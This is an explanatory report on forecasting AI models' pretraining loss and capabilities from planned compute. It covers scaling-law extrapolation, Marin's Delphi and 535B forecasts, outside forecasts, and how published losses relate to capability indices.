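The developer starts with a recipe, a set of rules that turns a compute budget into a full configuration. The rules cover the architecture, the mixture of text, the split of compute between parameters and tokens, and settings such as the learning rate. The settings can differ between sizes as long as they change by rule. In the recipe that Dial describes for the 535B model, multiplying the number of tokens by ten multiplies the learning rate by 0.45, and doubling the width of the layers multiplies it by 0.79.

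The developer then trains a ladder of small models, which all follow the recipe at increasing budgets, and measures each model's loss on the same held-out text. The last step is to fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned compute:

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

The floor corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula. That formula has separate terms for parameters and tokens, but one term is roughly enough here because the recipe sets both for any given compute budget. The loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes such a power law as a straight line on a log-log plot.

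Suppose a developer has trained three small models and plans a run of 10^24 FLOPs. All the numbers here are invented.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.80 (measured) | 1.25 |
| 10^21 | 2.55 (measured) | 1.00 |
| 10^22 | 2.35 (measured) | 0.80 |
| 10^23 | 2.19 (forecast) | 0.64 |
| 10^24 | 2.06 (forecast) | 0.51 |

The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.25 and the next lowered it by 0.20, 0.8 times as much. If this continues, the next two will lower it by 0.16 and 0.13, giving 2.06 at 10^24 FLOPs. All the reductions from 10^20 FLOPs onward total 0.25 / (1 − 0.8), or 1.25, so the floor is 2.80 − 1.25 = 1.55. The exponent α is 0.097, because 10^(−0.097) is 0.8.

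With only three measurements, an error of 0.01 in the middle model's loss changes the forecast by about 0.05. If that loss were 2.56 instead of 2.55, the forecast would fall to 2.01, and if it were 2.54, the forecast would rise to 2.11. Most of this sensitivity comes from estimating the floor from so little data. If the developer instead fixes the floor at 1.5 and fits only A and α, the forecast stays at about 2.06 for all three losses. Even a poor choice of floor has a small effect, since fixing it at 1.3 gives 2.03. The developer can also train more small models to average out the noise.

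The loss curve is nearly flat at large budgets, so a small error in forecast loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute. In the example, a 1% error in the loss is 0.02, about the change from using 1.5 times as much compute. A 0.2% error in the loss corresponds to only about an 8% error in compute.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* made the method widely known in March 2023. OpenAI had fitted a power law to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with 10,000 times less compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training data. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is right, those small models used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs.

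OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming skill, measured by its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The score is the share of a model's programs that pass the tests. OpenAI extrapolated from the scores of models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and came close to the actual result. It wrote that it had recorded this prediction before training finished, but it published the prediction only after GPT-4 was complete, together with the result. It also left out the model sizes and compute that an outsider would need to repeat the calculation.

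OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given what the person knew at the time, regardless of whether the person won. OpenAI's successive models did worse on the task as they grew, up to and including GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

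### Delphi

Marin's Delphi models, released in 2026, all follow one recipe, with training budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio. Before training it, Marin publicly forecast its final loss from the smaller models and was within 0.2%.

The engineers designed the recipe so that they would have to extrapolate few settings from small runs to large ones. Developers normally tune weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters from growing too large. Delphi's optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, holds each matrix of parameters at its original overall size, so weight decay is unnecessary. A fixed rule lowers the learning rate for longer runs.

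At each small compute budget, the engineers trained several models with different balances of parameters and training tokens to find the best one. Some were deliberately lopsided. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026) documents a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 7 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. For the same compute, the Chinchilla formula gives about 1.6 billion parameters and 32 billion tokens.

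Marin's statement that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run itself greatly understates the compute needed for the first forecast made with a recipe. The largest of the small runs used 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, which is 333 times less than the large run's 10^23, but Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, count 81 runs at or below 3 × 10^20. Together they could have used up to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, about a quarter of the large run's compute, though the true total must be lower because many were much smaller than the largest. The engineers also ran 3,737 trials to choose the optimizer's settings, though a developer can reuse a recipe for later runs.

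The 0.2% error may also have been partly luck. Li and Liu rescored Marin's forecast on seven Delphi runs, three at 10^21 FLOPs, three at 10^22 and the one at 10^23, and found a mean error of 0.018. At a plausible loss of 2 to 3, a 0.2% error is only 0.004 to 0.006. If both results refer to the same forecast, Marin's predictions for the six smaller runs must have been off by about 0.02 on average, even though those runs required a shorter extrapolation.

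The fitting method made a large difference. Li and Liu fitted the standard Chinchilla formula to the same 81 runs Marin used and extrapolated to the seven larger ones. The mean error was 0.149, eight times that of Marin's forecast.

Marin used a second regression to forecast scores on three benchmarks, MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Scores can't be extrapolated directly from models this small because they stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, even though the probabilities that models give to correct answers improve smoothly. On a question with four options, for example, a model might raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20% and still choose another option. Marin therefore extrapolated the probabilities from small models to large ones, then converted them into scores with an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside Delphi. The conversion works only if Delphi models get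 the same scores as those other models when their probabilities are the same.

### Forecasts for Marin's mixture-of-experts models

Marin has published a loss forecast before each of three mixture-of-experts runs. One model had 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOPs. Liang (2026) gave the forecast as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall reports that the result was within 1% of the forecast. The site that reposted Liang's announcement says the model beat the forecast, which would put the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

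The next model, Snowball, had 67 billion total parameters, 2 billion of them active. It trained on 10 trillion tokens, so its compute was similar, at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Dial reports that Snowball also finished within 1% of its target and that neither run had a loss spike. The two losses can't be compared because Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

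These results are good evidence for the method because Marin published the forecasts in advance and the models were quite different in shape. They are weaker evidence about much larger runs, since both models used about as much compute as the largest Delphi model.

The 535B run tested forecasting at about 25 times the compute of the two runs before it. Marin made the forecast from four small models, the largest of which used about a 300th of the main run's compute. Because the training text would change during the run, the team forecast the loss on Paloma, a fixed collection of test text from many sources. According to Open Athena, the forecast was a lower bound on the model's performance, because the team intended to keep improving the model during training.

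Marin doesn't seem to have published a final Paloma loss for the 535B model, so its forecast for the finished run can't be checked yet. Dial's curve for the whole run shows the loss on the training text instead. The team also changed the data mixture and lengthened the text sequences partway through, which affected that loss. Even a final Paloma loss well below the forecast would be hard to interpret, since some of the gap would come from these changes, which the forecast did not cover. Hall wrote in early September that the run was "lining up with our predictions", but it had only been going for a couple of weeks.

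### An outside forecast of the 535B run

Li and Liu made their own forecast of the 535B run while it was in progress. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose model that predicts missing values in a table from the complete rows. Each row gave the compute, the share of training completed, the number of active parameters and the loss for one measurement of a training run. The table held 77 measurements from Marin's four small models and the first five from the 535B run, which covered the first 3.84% of its training.

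They saved the forecast on 25 August 2026, about five hours before the next measurement. By 24 September the public log held 14 more measurements, the last taken at 14.6% of training. The table compares three predictors on these 14.

| Predictor | Measurements used | Mean error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's own scaling law | Four small models | 0.0576 |
| TabPFN | Four small models | 0.0788 |
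| TabPFN | Four small models and the first 3.84% of the main run | 0.0216 |

The loss was still about 2.25 at the last of these measurements, so the errors in the first and third rows were at most about 2.6% and 1% of the loss. Marin's own law had a floor of 1.5, and Marin fitted A and α separately for each stage of training. For example, it forecast the loss at 10% of the main run from the small models' losses at 10% of their own runs.

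TabPFN did better than Marin's law only when it had the run's first five measurements. Without them it did worse, so a developer deciding whether to launch the run would have been better off with the law. Marin's law might have done as well as TabPFN if Marin had updated it with the same five measurements, but Li and Liu didn't test this.

The Delphi results suggest that early measurements from a large run matter more than the choice of predictor. Adding the first 20% of each of the seven larger Delphi runs to TabPFN's input reduced its average error on the rest by 56%, although only four of the seven forecasts improved. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did slightly better than TabPFN with the same information. Assuming that the loss would stay at its last observed value gave an error about seven times as large as either method's.

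Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after two of the 14 measurements had arrived, so the forecast was not fully preregistered. The timestamp comes from their own version-control system. They plan to release the code and forecast protocol when the paper is accepted, so for now readers have to trust their account of the timing.

All 14 measurements fell inside the forecast's 90% interval, but this is weaker support than 14 independent measurements would give, because neighbouring points on one smooth curve are likely to be right or wrong together. For the end of training, Li and Liu forecast a loss of 2.031, with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455. The model's loss was already below 2.455 at 14.6% of training, so the interval included outcomes in which the model got worse over the remaining 85%.

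### Language models as forecasters

A language model can read a training run's code and description as well as its numbers. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps it forecast the rest of the run. They collected 682 real runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run with its settings, description and code, and asked for the values at eight later points. They scored each forecast by how much it reduced the error compared with repeating the last observed value, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast.

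| Kind of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

On loss curves, the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had about a third of the error of repeating the last value. This was only slightly better than a method that used no information about the experiment. Loss curves are smooth, so their first part contains most of the information needed to predict the rest. The experiment's description and code are more useful for predicting reward curves, which are noisy, and about a third of the best model's advantage there came from reading them.

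The language models did worse outside well-documented projects. On runs that individual users had posted to Hugging Face, often with few measurements, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.65 on loss curves to 0.31. No method could reliably predict which runs would later fail, so a forecast of a large run's loss has to assume that nothing goes wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also tried forecasting the progress of AI agents doing research tasks. For a single agent's run, the language models did no better than a forecast that repeated the last value. Given several runs of each task together, they could rank the tasks fairly well by how much improvement remained.

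Adding other runs from the same project to the prompt cut the error in predicting loss curves by 39%, while access to a programming environment and literature search made little difference. This fits the results from Marin, where the forecasters relied on small models that followed the same recipe.

Language models had a clear advantage when the training method was due to change later in the run, which curve fitting can't account for. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed in one code change, which took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early curves couldn't show which model would finish ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and picked the right model in all 36 pairs, while picking the current leader worked in only 46% of them. The experiment tested only which model would finish ahead, not by how much.

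### When the forecasts fail

Extrapolating from small runs is valid only if the recipe behaves the same way in the large run, and some techniques behave differently at different scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that give little benefit or even do harm in small runs but help a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10^20 FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who compared the designs using only tiny runs would see almost no reason to choose mixture-of-experts.

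Magic, a start-up that trains coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. To test a change, it trains three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and keeps the change only if a curve fitted to their results suggests that it will help at scale. Every few weeks it also trains a model at a tenth of full size.

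Magic published losses for four models trained with its current recipe, at about 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOPs. The losses are in bits per byte of text, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. The table shows the loss the method above would have predicted for the largest model from the other three, assuming the smallest used exactly 10^21 FLOPs.

| Test text | Three smaller models | Forecast for the largest | Actual |
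|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.194 |
| Research papers | 0.527, 0.463, 0.407 | 0.368 | 0.383 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 | 0.545 | 0.587 |

All three forecasts would have been too optimistic, by 3%, 4% and 7%. If the smallest model used 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, the errors shrink to between 1% and 3%, but all three forecasts are still too optimistic. These results show that a recipe can improve smoothly over a hundredfold range and then gain less than expected from the next tenfold increase, and that three measurements are too few to detect this slowdown. Magic does not comment on it.

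A run can also become unstable, as Marin's 32B run did after about 70,000 steps. Marin had seen fewer loss spikes in its 70B trials, and a curve fitted to the losses of stable small runs would not have predicted the instability.

For the 535B model, Dial's team looked for this kind of problem by testing settings beyond their planned values. In one small model, the training signal for the embedding table spiked to about 6 times its typical size at the planned learning rate. With the table's learning rate raised by 20%, the spikes reached about 60 times the typical size, and with it raised by 40%, about 700 times. The planned setting had looked fine but was close to failing, so the engineers changed how they trained the embedding table.

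### Why outsiders can rarely make these forecasts

Li and Liu are not part of the Marin project, but they could forecast its 535B run because Marin publishes its logs, including those of the small models. Outsiders don't have the small runs or the recipe for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they usually don't know its size, its data or any changes made during training.

For an outsider predicting a model's loss, not knowing the training recipe is a bigger problem than uncertainty about compute. In the invented example, an outsider who had the developer's curve but underestimated the planned compute by a factor of two would predict a loss only 0.04 too high. Recipes differ in efficiency by much more than a factor of two. Magic matched the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretrained model with about 50 times less compute, and an efficiency gain of that size lowers the loss on the invented curve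 by 0.16. Even with an exact leaked compute figure, an outsider would therefore predict the loss much less accurately than the developer.

Companies have a reason to keep this information private. When OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss in late 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the decision had taken some thought because the figures show competitors where the company stands, as quoted by TheZvi. OpenAI had also withheld the absolute compute of GPT-4's small runs, reporting it only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

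The published losses would still be hard to use for a forecast. They come from models with different recipes, so a curve through them mixes the effects of compute and better methods. TheZvi notes that tokenizer and data choices also change the loss, and is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected its figures for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. An outsider can avoid the tokenizer problem by measuring bits per byte, as Magic did for open models, but only after the developer has released the model's parameters.

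## What planned scale predicts about capability, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' pretraining losses almost entirely private until late 2026, when, within two weeks of each other, both published loss histories going back several years. Outsiders could then compare a model's loss with its capability. A forecaster who knew a model's compute and training recipe before its release could have worked out its loss. The loss would have given a rough idea of the model's capability as long as the developer kept the same post-training methods. After developers began changing those methods in late 2024, neither compute nor loss would have ranked OpenAI's models correctly by capability.

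### The published losses

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, on held-out code from its own codebase. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 40%.

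Pachocki argues that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities that a model gained by learning to predict a vast amount of data. If he is right, the loss is the best single guide to how far AI has come. His main evidence is the order in which abilities appeared as OpenAI's loss fell, as Free Press Journal sets out:

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed |
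|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful reasoning in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | At least 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% | Not reached yet; OpenAI expects new abilities but can't name them |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Nearly all of the earlier fall came in one step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

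Anthropic's answer came from Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He doubts that it can serve as a limit on development, a use Pachocki had also proposed. Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

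Microsoft got around that problem by testing its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's held-out code, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It got 0.819. TheZvi quotes Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI work, as putting this "in the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From scale to loss

When the training recipe stays the same, developers have forecast the loss of a large run to within about 1%. OpenAI's history gives a rough test of how well compute alone predicts loss when the recipe changes.

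According to OpenAI staff, GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's training compute. Its loss was 0.034 lower (0.876 against 0.91). A forecaster in early 2025 who assumed the same fall for every further tenfold increase would have predicted a loss of about 0.85 for a run of 10^27 FLOPs, which is about five times the estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's base model reached about 0.82. It must have used less compute than GPT-6 Astra, which used roughly 10^27 FLOPs, because OpenAI called Astra its largest run yet.

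On the same assumption, lowering the loss from 0.876 to 0.82 with compute alone would have taken about 45 times GPT-4.5's compute, or nearly 10^28 FLOPs. The actual figure would be higher, because each tenfold increase in compute usually lowers the loss by less than the one before. Better methods must therefore account for a large part of the 2026 drop. OpenAI says AI had meaningful input into the design of its latest models.

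Scale predicts loss very well for a developer that keeps using the same training recipe, but much less well for someone who knows only the compute figure.

### From loss to capability

Kaplan compared loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmark results into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* is a short guide to the method, which uses item response theory, a technique also used in educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model's expected result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A model can therefore get a score without taking every benchmark.

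Kaplan's scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which can include internal benchmarks. In April 2026 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview to distinguish that version from the public leaderboard. The table compares Kaplan's scores, as Faisal and IT之家 report them, with the public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the usual nickname for the October 2024 revision of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

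| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of ECI | Public ECI (error range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three | 133 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
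| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three | 140 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error ranges on the public index, and GPT-5 scores exactly 150, so Epoch AI presumably uses these two models to fix the scale. The two versions of the index agree to within about 2 points, so Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's private benchmarks.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's version. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores 12 points below o3. Ranking the four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, but it came third. The public error ranges of GPT-4.5 and o3 don't overlap, so measurement error doesn't explain the gap between them.

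GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first, so comparing them is the cleanest available way to measure how much a lower loss raises the score when the style of post-training is roughly constant. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher. At that rate, the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 accounts for less than 1 point of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o. Matching o3 through lower loss alone would have required a loss of about 0.84, which OpenAI reached only in 2026.

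Planned scale predicts the loss of the base model, before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3 to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps greatly with hard problems but doesn't change the base model's predictions. Pachocki acknowledges this in his list of caveats, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. Scores also depend on how much compute a model uses for each answer, which planned training figures don't include. Epoch AI scored o1 and o3 on their "high" reasoning settings and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking.

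The Claude models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 on the public index is small enough to be noise. The gain from 3.6 to 3.7 is clearer, and 3.7 is the only one of the three that Epoch AI lists with extended thinking.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A well-pretrained model will be at least fairly capable if the rest of its training goes well, and reinforcement learning can make it much more capable. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's kind of training, which would have been the most interesting test. If such a model had easily beaten o3, as Pachocki's view suggests it should, GPT-4.5's low score would show only that OpenAI hadn't yet drawn out what the model had learned.

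OpenAI's 2026 models come closest to that experiment. They combine heavy post-training with a much lower loss, and they are much more capable than the models before them. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-4 and a public ECI of 152. Lee gives 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The next table compares the steps using only the public index.

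| Step | Fall in loss | Rise in public ECI | Points per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.002 | 18 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0.08 | 10 | About 1.2 |

Even excluding o3, where the method changed, the capability gained per unit of loss reduction varies by a factor of 3.5. Some of this variation must be noise, since the error ranges for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are each about 18 points wide. The last row also overstates the effect of lower loss, because OpenAI had months to improve its post-training between the two models.

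OpenAI's models gained about 15 ECI points a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.2, while the loss barely moved apart from GPT-4.5. They gained about 19 points a year between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, while the loss fell faster than ever. The loss was therefore falling seven times as fast, but the index was rising only perhaps a quarter faster. The index had sped up more in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

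Pachocki could fairly reply that an index built from benchmarks is poor at detecting abilities nobody had thought to test. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and groundbreaking answers began only after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That is a real change that a few points on ECI don't convey. But TheZvi questions whether the lower loss caused the jump, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki agrees that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, went further, writing that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" this. A forecaster told in 2024 that OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.76 could have predicted a better model, but not that it would do original mathematics.

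Even the size of an improvement in loss is hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, called the floor. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 removes 24% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3, and 47% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in ability. The rates in the last table neither confirm nor rule this out.

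Loss would also predict capability less well if developers had a reason to lower it for its own sake. IT之家 reports that Kaplan warned loss would be easy to manipulate once it became a target, an instance of Goodhart's law. For example, a developer could train on more text resembling the test set, which would improve the loss more than the model.

The evidence supports the claim that lower loss goes with higher capability when post-training stays about the same, and each of OpenAI's steps has fit this pattern. The size of the capability gain is uncertain by a factor of three or more, and only the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 comes close to a controlled comparison.

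### From scale to capability

Few forecasters will know a model's loss in advance. They are more likely to have a leaked or estimated compute figure and to want to predict capability directly from it. The table combines Epoch AI's ECI scores with training compute. The compute figures for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are estimates, and the rest come from the rule of 6.

| Model | Released or announced | Training compute (FLOPs) | Public ECI |
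|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 104 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 117 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 110 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 150 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 137 |

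Large differences in compute predict which models score higher. The four models trained with less than 10^24 FLOPs all score lower than the four trained with more than 2 × 10^25. Within each group, compute barely predicts the score. Llama 3 8B scores above Megatron-Turing NLG with slightly less compute and two more years of progress in methods, though the error ranges on such old models are wide. GPT-5 scores 13 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a quarter of its compute, and 22 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with 1.3 times its compute.

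Even an accurate leak of GPT-5's training compute would have suggested that it would be worse than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute and scored 11 points more. GPT-5 used an estimated 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, which is 0.38 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. At the same rate, it would have scored about 4 points more than GPT-4, or 130, but it scored 150.

Customers also can't tell from a single score or a compute figure which tasks a model is good at. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index, but Lee notes that Astra trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

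The strongest statistical case for compute comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones for models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. Most of these were versions of open models that developers and hobbyists had post-trained in all sorts of ways. Instead of asking what an average model scores, they asked what the best could reach from a given pretraining budget. They defined the best as the 98th percentile, meaning that 98% of models with that compute score lower, and described it with an S-shaped curve:

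attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C)

C is the pretraining compute, σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, y₀ is the starting level, L is the height of the climb, and a and β set where the climb happens and how steep it is. For a budget of 10^24 FLOPs the curves give these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions exactly | 83% |
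| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across academic subjects | 56% |
| MATH level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning through long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To test whether such a curve lasts, Zhang and colleagues split the models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked whether 98% of the models in the next fell below it. On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On mathematics, more of the newer models than expected scored above the curve, and the curve kept rising. IFEval showed the same pattern more weakly in the earliest test.

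The split between benchmarks makes sense because post-training had more to add on some than on others. Zhang and colleagues found that on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the best results reached after post-training. On hard mathematics and instruction-following they scored far lower, and better post-training kept raising scores. Some base models scored lower than others trained with less compute. The best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute, partly because the best of many attempts varies less than a single model's score.

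These results are less useful for predicting how a planned model will perform than they may seem. A curve that ignored compute and gave every model the same ceiling had an average coverage error of 3.6%, compared with 2.2% for the S-shaped curve. On a measure that also counts the size of each miss, knowing the compute reduced the error by 21%. The tests on successive periods covered predictions only a few months ahead and within the range of compute already seen, while a leaked plan may concern a model that is a year away and larger than any before it. The 98th percentile describes the best of many attempts by many people, so the one model a company releases could fall well below it.

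Release date may predict a model's capability better than planned compute does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict AI agents' benchmark scores, testing each on past data. Some predicted scores directly from compute or release date, and others used an intermediate measure. Apollo Research, a safety organisation involved in the study, began its summary with forecasts that did not use compute. These predicted a model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, from its release date, and then predicted benchmark scores from that rating. Release date reflects both compute and methods, since both have improved over time, while a compute figure reflects only compute.

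The same study made separate forecasts for models given better tools, prompts and supporting software, which can raise an agent's score without changing the model. Anyone forecasting from scale also has to make assumptions about that work, much of which happens after release.

Scale is only a rough predictor of capability when models are built with different methods. A hundredfold difference in compute helps predict which model is more capable, but a twofold difference doesn't. The best score attainable with a given amount of compute stayed steady for months at a time on knowledge tests but kept rising on reasoning tests, and most of the gains since 2024 have come from reasoning.

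Better public data could sharpen this estimate, but developers have been publishing less of it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to build a forecast from public data on 62 AI systems, but only seven had both a training-compute estimate and a time horizon from METR. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. All 35 open models had compute figures but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Developers choose which figures to disclose, so Costa warns against treating the gaps as random. A trend line through the seven systems couldn't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, data or evaluation methods.

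## How often planned figures change, and by how much

The table compares planned and released figures for models from GPT-NeoX-20B to GPT-6 Astra. It matches each plan to a released model by product name, except for GPT-4.5, which it matches by training run. Two of the planned figures were internal designs that the developer disclosed only after release, so outsiders could not have used them in a forecast.

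| Model | Kind of planned figure | Planned | Released | Drift ratio | Change of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside guess (parameter trend) | 20 trillion | 1.8 trillion total (leak) | 0.09 | No date given |
| GPT-4 | Outside guess (three compute trends) | 3.3 × 10^24, 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^26 FLOPs | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs (estimate) | 6, 1.3 and 0.07 | No date given |
| GPT-5 | Outside guess (hundredfold trend) | 2 × 10^27 FLOPs | 5 × 10^25 FLOPs (estimate) | 0.02 | No date given |
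| GPT-6 Astra | Outside guess (hundredfold trend) | 2 × 10^29 FLOPs | About 10^27 FLOPs (estimate) | 0.005 | No date given |
| GPT-4 | Leak (Feldman) | 100 trillion | 1.8 trillion total (leak) | 0.018 | 19 months, not "several years" |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Announced target | 175 billion | 20 billion | 0.11 | No date given |
| GPT-4 | Announced target (Altman's remark) | About 175 billion | 280 billion active, 1.8 trillion total (leak) | 1.6 or 10 | No date given |
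| GPT-4.5 | Announced target (told after the run) | 10 times GPT-4's compute | About 10 times (staff accounts) | About 1 | About 8 months late |
| Marin 535B | Internal design, disclosed later | 360 billion | 535 billion | 1.5 | No date given |
| Trinity Large | Internal design, disclosed later | 420 billion | 398 billion | 0.95 | On time, as a preview |
| OPT-175B | Launch configuration | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1 | No date given |
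| BLOOM | Launch configuration | 176 billion | 176 billion | 1 | No date given |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Launch configuration | 405 billion | 405 billion | 1 | No date given |
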